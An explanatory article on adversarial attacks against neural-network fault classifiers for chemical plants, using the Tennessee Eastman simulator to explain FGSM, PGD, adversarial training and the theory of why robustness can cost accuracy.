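# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in safety-critical fault classifiers

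## What is a fault classifier, and how can it be attacked?

A fault classifier is a machine-learning model that uses sensor readings from a plant or machine to identify the fault, if there is one. Process industries have monitored their equipment with multivariate statistics for decades. Much of the research has since moved to neural networks, which can capture nonlinear patterns and patterns over time that simpler statistical models miss. However, deliberate changes to the readings, too small for an operator to notice, can make these networks identify the wrong fault or none at all. Defences against such attacks often make the classifier less accurate on unaltered data, which is a serious drawback in a plant where a missed fault can injure people.

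### From sensor readings to a fault name

A fault detector only separates normal from abnormal operation, while a fault classifier also identifies the fault, choosing from a fixed list that includes "normal". For example, some chemical reactors give off heat, which cooling water carries away, and a controller opens the water valve further whenever the reactor warms up. If the water starts to arrive warmer than it should, the controller brings the reactor temperature back to its usual value, and the main trace left in the data is a valve that is further open than normal. A fault detector should raise an alarm here, and a fault classifier should output "cooling-water inlet temperature".

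If the classifier outputs "normal" instead, nobody intervenes. If the water gets warmer still, the valve reaches its limit, and temperature and pressure climb until a protective system stops the plant. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sulphuric acid tank that can overflow unnoticed when an attacker falsifies the flow readings and the model flags nothing.

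Much of a classifier's value over a plain detector comes from telling people where to look. A wrong fault name sends the crew to the wrong equipment, such as the condenser when the trouble is in the reactor's water supply. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) traces a classifier's decisions back to individual inputs to help identify the subsystem where a fault occurred.

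False alarms take up staff time and, if operators act on them, reduce production. Operators also learn to ignore a system that raises them often. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, therefore compares fault detectors at a false-alarm rate that a control room could handle, such as 0.1%. On a plant that delivers one set of readings every three minutes, 0.1% means roughly one false alarm every two days, whereas 5% would mean 24 a day.

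Accuracy, the usual score in research on attacks, counts all of these errors equally, although an operator would not. A figure such as "90% accurate" doesn't show which errors make up the other 10%.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a benchmark of six attacks and five established defences, define the task as follows. At each time step the plant produces d readings. The classifier f takes a window x of the last k time steps, a table of k × d numbers. It returns m numbers between 0 and 1, one for normal operation and one for each fault, and its answer is the class with the largest number. Training searches for the f with the lowest average loss l(f(x), y) over the training windows, where y is the correct label. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to the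 correct answer, which is close to zero when f is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong.

### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Few companies publish data from their own plant failures, so most of this research uses a simulator. The most popular is the Tennessee Eastman Process, which simulates a plant with a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a vapour-liquid separator and a stripper. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) introduced it as a test problem for control engineers. Gases react to form two liquid products, and the reactions give off heat, as in the example above. The simulated plant has a shutdown limit at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, consider the simulator's basis in a real process one of its strengths.

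Each time step in the data holds 52 values. According to *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), 22 are continuous measurements such as temperatures, pressures and levels, 19 are chemical compositions, and 11 are manipulated variables, the settings controllers use to act on the plant. The literature tends to call all of them sensor values, somewhat loosely, so an attack that alters "all 52 sensors" also falsifies laboratory-style analyses and the record of the controllers' actions.

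The faults vary just as much. Faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, 8 to 12 are random variations, 13 is a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, and 14 and 15 are sticking valves. Downs and Vogel left several of faults 16 to 20 unidentified. Bathelt and colleagues later added faults 21 to 28, which are random variations in feed temperatures, feed pressures and cooling-water pressure. In the list that *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) reproduces, fault 4 is warm cooling water at the reactor inlet and fault 6 is the loss of feed A. Some faults barely show in the data, and *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) describes faults 3, 9 and 15 as widely regarded as undetectable. A classifier that has to cover the full list will therefore lose some accuracy even without an attack.

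Attack research needs a lot of training data, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe their source as an extended version of the dataset from Reinartz and colleagues, with these dimensions:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Values per time step | 52 |
| Fault types | 28 |
| Simulation runs per fault type | 100 |
| Time steps per run | 2,000 |

That comes to 5.6 million time steps. The dataset's page, *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, lists 500 simulations per fault rather than 100, and six operating modes, so the benchmark's description covers only part of the available data. Each run lasts 100 simulated hours, with a reading every three minutes. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used windows of 32 time steps as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Each window therefore covers about an hour and a half and contains 32 × 52 = 1,664 numbers, all of which an attacker might change.

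Results from a simulator need some caution even when no one is attacking the classifier. Blakely cites a benchmark of thirty anomaly-detection methods whose average scores on two pilot plants were far below those commonly published for the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to a trained model's input that makes the model answer wrongly. In a plant, an attacker might change the data anywhere between the instruments and the computer that runs the classifier, to hide a real fault, disguise it as another, or simulate a fault in a healthy plant. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the training data, so the model is already defective when it enters service.

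Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε. It is the most that the attacker may change any single reading:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original window, x′ is the altered one, and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. Sensors measure in different units, so researchers first standardise the data by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.05 then allows a shift of one twentieth of a standard deviation, or 0.1 °C for a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested values of ε up to 0.3, reasoning that an attack should escape both human and automatic checks. The attacker can change all 1,664 entries of a window at once, each by up to ε.

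Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

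Researchers disagree about how seriously to take white-box results. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because attackers can seldom mount them against real industrial systems. NIST accepts that white-box tests rest on a very strong assumption, but defends them because they show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. White-box results may also apply to attackers who cannot see inside the classifier. An attacker who has recorded enough of its inputs and outputs can train a substitute network on them, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and send the resulting readings to the real classifier. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried this and found it about as damaging as attacking the real model directly.

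### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks on fault classifiers work with the gradient of the loss. In training, the gradient shows how to change the model's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and asks how to change the input so that the loss rises. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

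x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ l(f(x), y))

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓ l, has one number per reading. A positive number means that raising that reading would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every reading by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The budget caps the change to each reading separately, so changing one reading less would not let the attacker change another more.

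A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanics. Take a linear classifier with two inputs and two possible answers, "normal" and "partial loss of feed". Input x₁ is the feed flow and x₂ the opening of the feed valve, both in standard deviations from their means. When feed runs short, the flow reads low and the controller opens the valve, so a sensible model gives the flow a negative weight and the valve a positive one:

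s = −2x₁ + x₂ − 1

A score s above zero means "partial loss of feed", and the model assigns this answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Early in a real fault, the flow is −0.45 and the valve is 0.30. The score is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so the classifier narrowly identifies the fault correctly.

For a window whose true label is the fault, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its gradient at this point is −0.45 × (−2, 1), or (0.90, −0.45). The signs are plus and minus: raise the flow reading and lower the valve reading. With a budget of ε = 0.1, one FGSM step has this effect:

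| | Honest reading | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow, x₁ | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Valve opening, x₂ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score, s | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Probability of fault | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Answer | partial loss of feed | normal |

Two shifts of a tenth of a standard deviation hid the fault. In a linear model, this attack changes the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The score before the attack was 0.2, so any ε above 0.2/3, about 0.067, would have hidden the fault.

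Random errors of the same size are much less dangerous. With two sensors, there are four ways to shift both readings by ±0.1, and only one changes the answer. The difference grows with the number of readings, which is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why these attacks work. Suppose a linear classifier reads a full window of 1,664 numbers and gives each a weight of the same size w. FGSM shifts each number by ε, choosing the signs so that every shift moves the score in the same direction, for a total of 1,664 × εw. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by only about √1,664 × εw, or 41εw. A classifier can therefore cope well with sensor noise and still fail under a deliberate attack of the same amplitude.

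For linear models FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. In a neural network the gradient itself changes as the input moves, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ l(f(xᵢ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a reading more than ε from its original value, Clip_ε moves it back to a distance of ε. On the two-sensor example, PGD with α = 0.025 would reach the FGSM answer after four steps and stay there. On a real network, PGD tends to find more damaging inputs than FGSM, but it requires one gradient computation per step.

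Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how reliable PGD is as a test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns image classifiers, and they did not rule out rare, worse inputs that PGD misses. Fault-diagnosis studies also use DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest wrong answer, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

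### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and "security"

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test samples the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Strictly, a sample counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly for every x′ within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Researchers instead report the share of samples for which their attack found no harmful change. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed search does not prove that no such change exists.

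Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unmodified windows right, and PGD at ε = 0.1 finds changes that make it misclassify 400 of those 900. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and its robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a better attack causes errors on another 100 windows, that bound drops to 40% even though the model is the same, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

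The two numbers also don't show how much a defence reduced clean accuracy. Measuring that requires the clean accuracy of an undefended model (the same kind of model after ordinary training), as Bunzel (2026) argues for image classifiers in *VanillaBench*.

Papers on fault diagnosis often use "security" to mean robust accuracy, not network security such as firewalls and passwords. *Security Versus Accuracy* (Zhuo, Song and Ge, 2024), for example, treats adversarial security and adversarial robustness as the same thing. A classifier can score high on "security" in this sense even if it runs on an unprotected network.

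### Training on attacked samples

The most common defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. For each training window x, the procedure generates an attacked version x′ with FGSM or PGD, keeps the correct label y, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a combined loss:

L = l(f(x), y) + λ · l(f(x′), y)

The coefficient λ weights errors on attacked windows relative to errors on honest ones. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while λ = 1 weights both equally. In the two-sensor example, the honest loss was 0.60 and the attacked loss was 0.74, so the attacked window contributes 55% of the total loss at λ = 1 and 79% at λ = 3. At λ = 3, training therefore mainly targets the attacked loss.

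Goodfellow and colleagues wrote an equivalent formula in 2014, with weights α and 1 − α on the two losses (this α is not PGD's step size). They chose α = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1. Mądry and colleagues dropped the loss on unaltered inputs and trained only against the worst input that PGD could find. The formula approaches this method as λ grows very large.

The budget used to generate x′ determines how strong the attacks in training are, while λ determines how much they count. The gradient changes as the model's parameters change, so a shift that fooled the classifier earlier in training may later be harmless. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore generated new attacks throughout training.

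An attack on the linear classifier lowers the score of a faulty window by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Every nonzero weight therefore adds to the attack's effect, including the weights on sensors that carry only a little information about the fault. Adversarial training penalizes this effect, so it keeps a weight only if the sensor's information improves classification more than the added vulnerability harms it.

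## Why would robustness cost accuracy?

The weakly informative sensors that adversarial training discounts can together carry a lot of information about the fault, so a classifier that ignores them may do worse on unaltered data. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether this loss of accuracy follows from the data or from shortcomings in current models and training methods. The answer matters to an operator because more data or a larger model can make up for a shortcoming in training, but if the limit lies in the readings, the plant needs different ones, for instance from an extra sensor.

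### One coarse channel and 100 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which the loss is unavoidable. The construction is abstract, but its inputs can be read as sensors. Let y be the true state of a plant, +1 for a fault and −1 for normal operation, each half the time. The classifier receives two kinds of channel:

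- One coarse channel works like a switch and reads either +1 or −1. It matches y 95% of the time.
- Each of 100 weak channels reads 0.3y plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

The sign of a single weak channel matches the true state only 62% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 100 matches it about 99.9% of the time. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.3y and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1, so the average has the wrong sign only if the noise goes more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. Training for clean accuracy therefore favours the weak channels over the switch.

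Now suppose an attacker can change every reading by up to 0.6. All the channels have standard deviations close to 1, so this is ε = 0.6 in the usual units. The attacker shifts each weak channel by 0.6 away from the true state. Its mean goes from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the average is now right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the coarse channel, because a reading of +1 falls only to 0.4. A classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

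At smaller budgets the comparison comes out differently:

| Budget ε | Accuracy of the weak-channel average | Accuracy of the coarse channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 95% |

Up to an attack budget of about 0.135, the average is the better choice even under attack, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy and robustness begin to conflict once the attacker can undo a sizeable part of the 0.6 shift (from −0.3 to 0.3) that the fault causes here.

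A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of channel, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not escape the conflict. At ε = 0.6, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the coarse channel. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ.

The number 19 comes from windows in which the channels disagree. Suppose the switch indicates a fault while the weak channels indicate normal operation. On clean data, this happens when the plant is normal and the switch is wrong, which is the case in 5% of normal windows. Under attack, it also happens when the plant is faulty, the switch is right and the attacker has shifted the weak channels, which is the case in 95% of faulty windows. The shifted channels have exactly the same distribution as in a normal plant, so no classifier can distinguish the two situations.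 If it outputs "normal", it is right about the 5% and wrong about the 95%, and if it outputs "fault", the reverse is true. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% under attack, and 99% allows at most 19%.

The proof applies to any classifier and uses the true distributions, so neither a larger network nor unlimited training data would help. Ordinary training is also working as intended here. Tsipras and colleagues analyzed linear classifiers with slightly stronger weak channels (a mean of 0.4). They showed that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training ignores the weak channels and gives 95% on both.

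A budget of 0.6 is twice the largest budget in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark of Pozdnyakov and colleagues. But a smaller attack is enough when there are more weak channels. With d channels, a mean of 3/√d gives 99.9% clean accuracy, and a budget of twice that mean is enough to defeat the classifier. One window in the benchmark contains 1,664 numbers, which gives a mean of about 0.07 and a budget of about 0.15. Real readings from neighbouring sensors and time steps are not independent, so a window holds fewer than 1,664 separate pieces of evidence, and the budget needed would be above 0.15.

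Results on images fit this account, though they can't show that images have this structure. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Tsipras and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 29.5% to 95.1% and clean accuracy did not fall. When they trained on only a small part of MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but the benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss.

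### What if the classes are far apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) concluded instead that the trade-off is not inherent for real images. They measured the distance between two examples as the largest difference in any single input value. If every possible example of one class is more than 2ε from every possible example of any other class, a classifier exists that is always right, even under an attack that changes each input value by up to ε.

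The proof uses a classifier that outputs the class whose region is nearest to the input. An unattacked window lies inside the region of its own class and more than 2ε from every other region. An attack moves it by at most ε, so it stays within ε of its own region and more than ε from the others. The classifier therefore still outputs the correct class.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, about three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. They concluded that accurate and robust classifiers for these datasets should exist, and that training fails to find them.

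They also found that it seems to fail at extending robustness from training examples to new ones. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped somewhat. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and the robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. An undefended network with dropout still had 96.7% clean accuracy, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

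The theorem is sound, but the measurements support it less well than they seem to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns every example a class could produce, whereas they measured a finite sample. When each example has many inputs, samples can be far apart even if the classes overlap completely. In the Tsipras problem, for example, a faulty window and a normal window lie within 2ε = 1.2 of each other only if they differ by less than 1.2 in all 100 weak channels. The probability of this is about 0.56 for each channel and roughly 10⁻²⁵ for all 100 together. A dataset of any realistic size would therefore show well-separated classes, even though Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for this problem.

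A robust classifier for such a sample exists in a trivial sense, since one could draw a safe region around each window, but drawing the regions for the test windows would require already knowing their labels. For the same reason, the large gap between training and test images could mean that training generalizes badly, or that the classes overlap and the network has memorized its training data.

### Faults 3, 9 and 15

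For the Tennessee Eastman Process, there is more direct evidence about overlap than distances between samples. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* reports how well a fault detector separated each fault from normal operation. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the three faults that researchers widely regard as undetectable, with two others for comparison:

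| Fault | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Step in the temperature of feed D | 0.500 |
| 9 | Random variation in the temperature of feed D | 0.537 |
| 15 | Sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water | 0.519 |
| 4 | Step in the reactor's cooling-water temperature | 0.515 |
| 6 | Loss of feed A | 0.912 |

A low score from one detector doesn't prove that a fault is undetectable. Fault 4 scored about as badly as fault 15 but is not on the usual list of undetectable faults. The detector had trained only on fault-free data and averaged its error over all the readings, which can hide a change in a single valve. Stronger evidence that faults 3, 9 and 15 are undetectable is that researchers across the field have given up on detecting them, and comparison studies routinely leave them out.

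If windows from these faults really have nearly the same distribution as normal ones, the premise of Yang and colleagues fails for them, and no classifier could be accurate on them, let alone both accurate and robust. The Tsipras construction doesn't fit them either, because it needs a high clean accuracy that an attack can destroy. A classifier that is close to guessing on fault 3 has little accuracy for an attack to reduce. These faults therefore probably contribute little to the difference between defended and undefended classifiers.

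Fault 6, the loss of feed A, is the opposite case. The flow reading for that feed collapses, and a perturbation of a few tenths of a standard deviation can't hide the drop. That reading identifies the fault almost by itself, so robustness should barely reduce accuracy on it.

The loss should therefore be largest for faults in between, which a classifier can identify only by combining small deviations in many readings. A classifier with labelled examples of fault 3 might also find faint traces that a detector trained on normal data misses. It would then depend on weak channels, so a small attack could make it misclassify the fault.

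### When does overlap force a choice?

Overlapping classes limit both clean and robust accuracy, but a single classifier can sometimes maximize both. Suppose a classifier uses one reading, with mean +1 under a fault, mean −1 in normal operation, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold at zero gives the highest possible clean accuracy, 84%, and the highest possible robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, 76%.

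This changes when the classes have different spreads. In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a single reading, two classes and known probability distributions. Their attacker shifts the means or spreads of the distributions rather than altering each sample within a budget. They define a classifier's sensitivity as the rate at which its accuracy changes with the parameter that affects it most. They proved that the most accurate classifier is never the least sensitive, because a small move of its decision boundaries always lowers its sensitivity. Such a move generally lowers its accuracy too.

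One of the proof's two technical assumptions is that a single parameter has the largest effect on accuracy. When two parameters tie, the conflict can disappear, and the two means tie in the symmetric example above.

In their numerical example, one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and the other has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. They compared the most accurate classifier with one whose boundaries lie slightly further apart:

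| | Most accurate | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on honest data | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy after the attacker widens one class | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy after the attacker changes both classes | 68.1% | 69.4% |

The second classifier had 1.2 points lower clean accuracy and 40% lower sensitivity. The loss of accuracy was small because the accuracy curve is flat at its maximum, so a small step away from that point barely lowers accuracy, while sensitivity starts to fall at once. The first gain in robustness therefore requires little loss of accuracy, and each further gain requires more. The theorem covers only classifiers close to the most accurate one, so it doesn't determine how fast the loss grows. Al Makdah and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that a similar limit holds for more than two classes.

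With several sensor readings, accuracy and robustness conflict because they require different weights on the readings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the weights for two Gaussian classes when the attack budget limits the combined size of all the changes, not each change separately. If reading i is independent of the others, with mean ±μᵢ depending on the class and variance λᵢ, its best weight for clean accuracy is μᵢ/λᵢ. For robust accuracy, the best weight is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget.

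Suppose two sensors have the same mean shift of 1 and variances of 1 and 4. For clean accuracy, the quieter sensor should get four times the weight of the noisier one. For robust accuracy at a total budget of 0.94 (τ = 4), it should get only 1.6 times the weight. Moving from the clean weights to the robust ones lowers clean accuracy from 86.8% to 84.5% and raises robust accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6%. If the variances were equal, the clean and robust weights would give the same classifier, so there would be no conflict. Kumano proved that the conflict, where it exists, persists with unlimited data.

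### Too few samples

Some of the loss may come from a shortage of training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two Gaussian classes in which each of d readings has a typical mean of about +1 or −1, with the signs reversed between the classes. The noise in each reading is much larger, with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d (6.4 for d = 1,664).

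Nevertheless, a single labelled sample is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error, using the sample's readings as the weights. Each weight is then a little signal and a lot of noise. On clean data, the noise mostly cancels out across the readings while the signal adds up. But an attacker can shift each reading according to the sign of its weight, so that the noise adds up too. As in the FGSM example, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which noise increases. Averaging over n samples reduces this sum by dividing the noise in the weights by √n.

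Schmidt and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, about ε²√d samples are enough for a robust classifier, and that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d samples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better under attack than a coin toss. In a window of 1,664 readings, √d is about 41. The constants are unknown, so the result shows only that the data requirement grows with the number of readings, not that a fault classifier needs 41 times as much data. Kumano obtained the same scaling. To come equally close to the best achievable error, ordinary prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d.

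This loss disappears with enough data, because the classes in this model are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the effect in real images too. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training data well before robust accuracy did.

The shortage of data could be serious for fault classifiers. A simulator can generate any number of failures, but a real plant may have recorded a particular fault only a few times. Even the benchmark's 2,000 time steps per run provide far less information than 2,000 independent samples, because successive readings are similar.

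### Too simple a model

Nakkiran (2019) suggested another explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, which is that a robust classifier may exist but may have to be more complex than an accurate one. In the first of two constructions, each input is a switch that reads +1 or −1 and matches the true class only 51% of the time. A majority vote over 22,500 such switches would be right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift each reading halfway to zero, which changes the sum of the readings by far more than the majority's margin. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can get its robust error close to zero on this problem, however many switches there are. Among classifiers that add up a selection of switches, the robust error approaches 100% as the clean error approaches zero.

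Rounding every reading to the nearer of +1 and −1 before the vote removes the attack completely. Rounding makes the classifier nonlinear, and this small increase in complexity is enough to end the trade-off. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar effect with yes-or-no inputs, where adding a threshold reduced the number of samples needed for robustness to the number needed for clean accuracy. Rounding would not help with the Tsipras problem, because the weak channels vary continuously and rounding can't recover their original values.

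Nakkiran's second construction shows that the extra complexity can also be very large. One input reveals the class directly, but its amplitude is so small that an attacker can erase it. The remaining inputs also determine the class, but through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the first input and always be right, while a robust one has to compute the function. A plant might have a mild version of this, in which a fault shifts one reading slightly and is otherwise detectable only from the mass and energy balances of the whole process.

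Both constructions assume that a robust classifier exists. Nakkiran justifies this assumption for images by pointing out that people recognize them robustly. The justification is weaker for a chemical plant, because no human expert can look at 1,664 numbers and reliably recognize fault 3.

### How far does a small attack move the boundary?

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) dropped the restriction to simple models in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They compared the most accurate possible classifier for two classes with the most robust one for a given ε, allowing both to divide the space of readings in any way. They proved that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two divisions is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

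They assume that the probability densities of the classes are continuous, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The second condition would be hard to meet for classes that are almost equally likely over a wide area, as normal operation and fault 3 may be.

"Accuracy" here means the position of the boundary, not the share of correct answers, but the position affects that share. Both classes are about equally likely close to the boundary, so misplacing it slightly causes few additional errors. Their number grows roughly with the square of the displacement. For a smooth boundary, halving a small budget should therefore cut the upper limit on the lost clean accuracy to about a quarter. Al Makdah and colleagues' result also suggests that a small gain in robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

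This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Their 19δ limit holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers, so flexibility alone cannot remove the limit. The two results cover attacks of different sizes. The 19δ limit applies once the attacker can shift a weak channel by as much as the fault does, whereas the 2026 theorem gives a usefully tight bound for small attack budgets.

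There is also a version for finite data, but it is of little practical use for a whole plant because the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For a single time step with d = 52 readings and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁷⁸ samples, ignoring constants. The finite-data guarantee is realistic only for a classifier with a few inputs.

### Which losses could an operator avoid?

Part of the loss of accuracy is permanent for a given set of sensors and a given limit on how far an attacker can shift their readings. If the attacker can shift the readings from a faulty plant until they have the same distribution as unaltered readings that need a different label, no classifier can get both right. Recording more failures or training a larger network won't remove this part of the loss.

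Limiting what the attacker can reach will ease the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In the Tsipras problem, suppose the operator secures 80 of the 100 weak channels, and the attacker can shift only the other 20 by 0.6 each. The average of the 100 channels is then right 96.4% of the time under attack, which is better than the coarse channel, and it is still right 99.9% of the time on unattacked data. A sensor that responds more strongly to the fault would have a similar effect.

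Other losses are avoidable in principle. More data reduces the noise in a classifier's weights, and a more flexible model can learn operations such as rounding that a simple one can't represent. Better training may narrow the gap further, as dropout did on SVHN.

These causes are hard to tell apart on a real classifier, but some experiments help. If robust accuracy is low even on the training windows, the model may be too simple, and a larger one is worth trying. If it is high on the training windows but low on new ones, the cause could be either too little data or overlapping classes, and only training on more data can show which. This is easy to test with the Tennessee Eastman simulator, since the published dataset has 500 runs per fault and the benchmark used 100. If robust accuracy on new runs keeps rising as the training set grows, without a fall in clean accuracy, then part of the cost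 was due to too little data. If it levels off and a larger network doesn't raise it either, the remaining loss is probably due to overlap between the classes' readings.

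## How is the trade-off measured, and when do the measurements mislead?

An operator has to rely on measured accuracies to judge whether more data or a larger network has made a classifier more robust. These accuracies depend not only on the classifier but also on the attack, its budget and the mix of faults in the test data. Researchers usually present them in two kinds of plot. A budget curve shows one model's accuracy as the attacker's budget grows, and a trade-off curve compares several models at one budget.

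### One model at many budgets

A budget curve starts at ε = 0 with the model's clean accuracy. It can only stay level or fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

Testers can draw the curve by running PGD again at each budget, but a minimum-norm attack is quicker because one run on each window is enough for the whole curve. The attack searches for the smallest change to each window that makes the model misclassify it. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) describes one that lowers its limit on the change whenever the model misclassifies the altered window and raises it whenever the model still classifies the window correctly.

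Suppose a classifier gets one of ten windows wrong without any attack, and the smallest harmful changes to the other nine are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60 standard deviations. Its accuracy is 90% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.3. These figures are upper bounds, as is any robust accuracy measured by an attack.

Comparisons at a single budget are fragile because the curves of two models can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small image networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The budgets are fractions of the pixel range, and the percentages are robust accuracies:

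| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training is the best of these defences at the smallest budget and the worst at the other two, so a paper that tested only one budget could have recommended either adversarial training or the robust loss, depending on which it chose. Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported a single budget.

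The problem persists in newer models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models at a range of budgets that limited the overall size of the change, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. The model that ranked first when each pixel had its own limit fell into the bottom half under the other three kinds of limit, one of which restricted how many inputs the attacker could change. A fault classifier that withstands small errors in all 52 readings may therefore fail when an attacker makes large changes to three of them.

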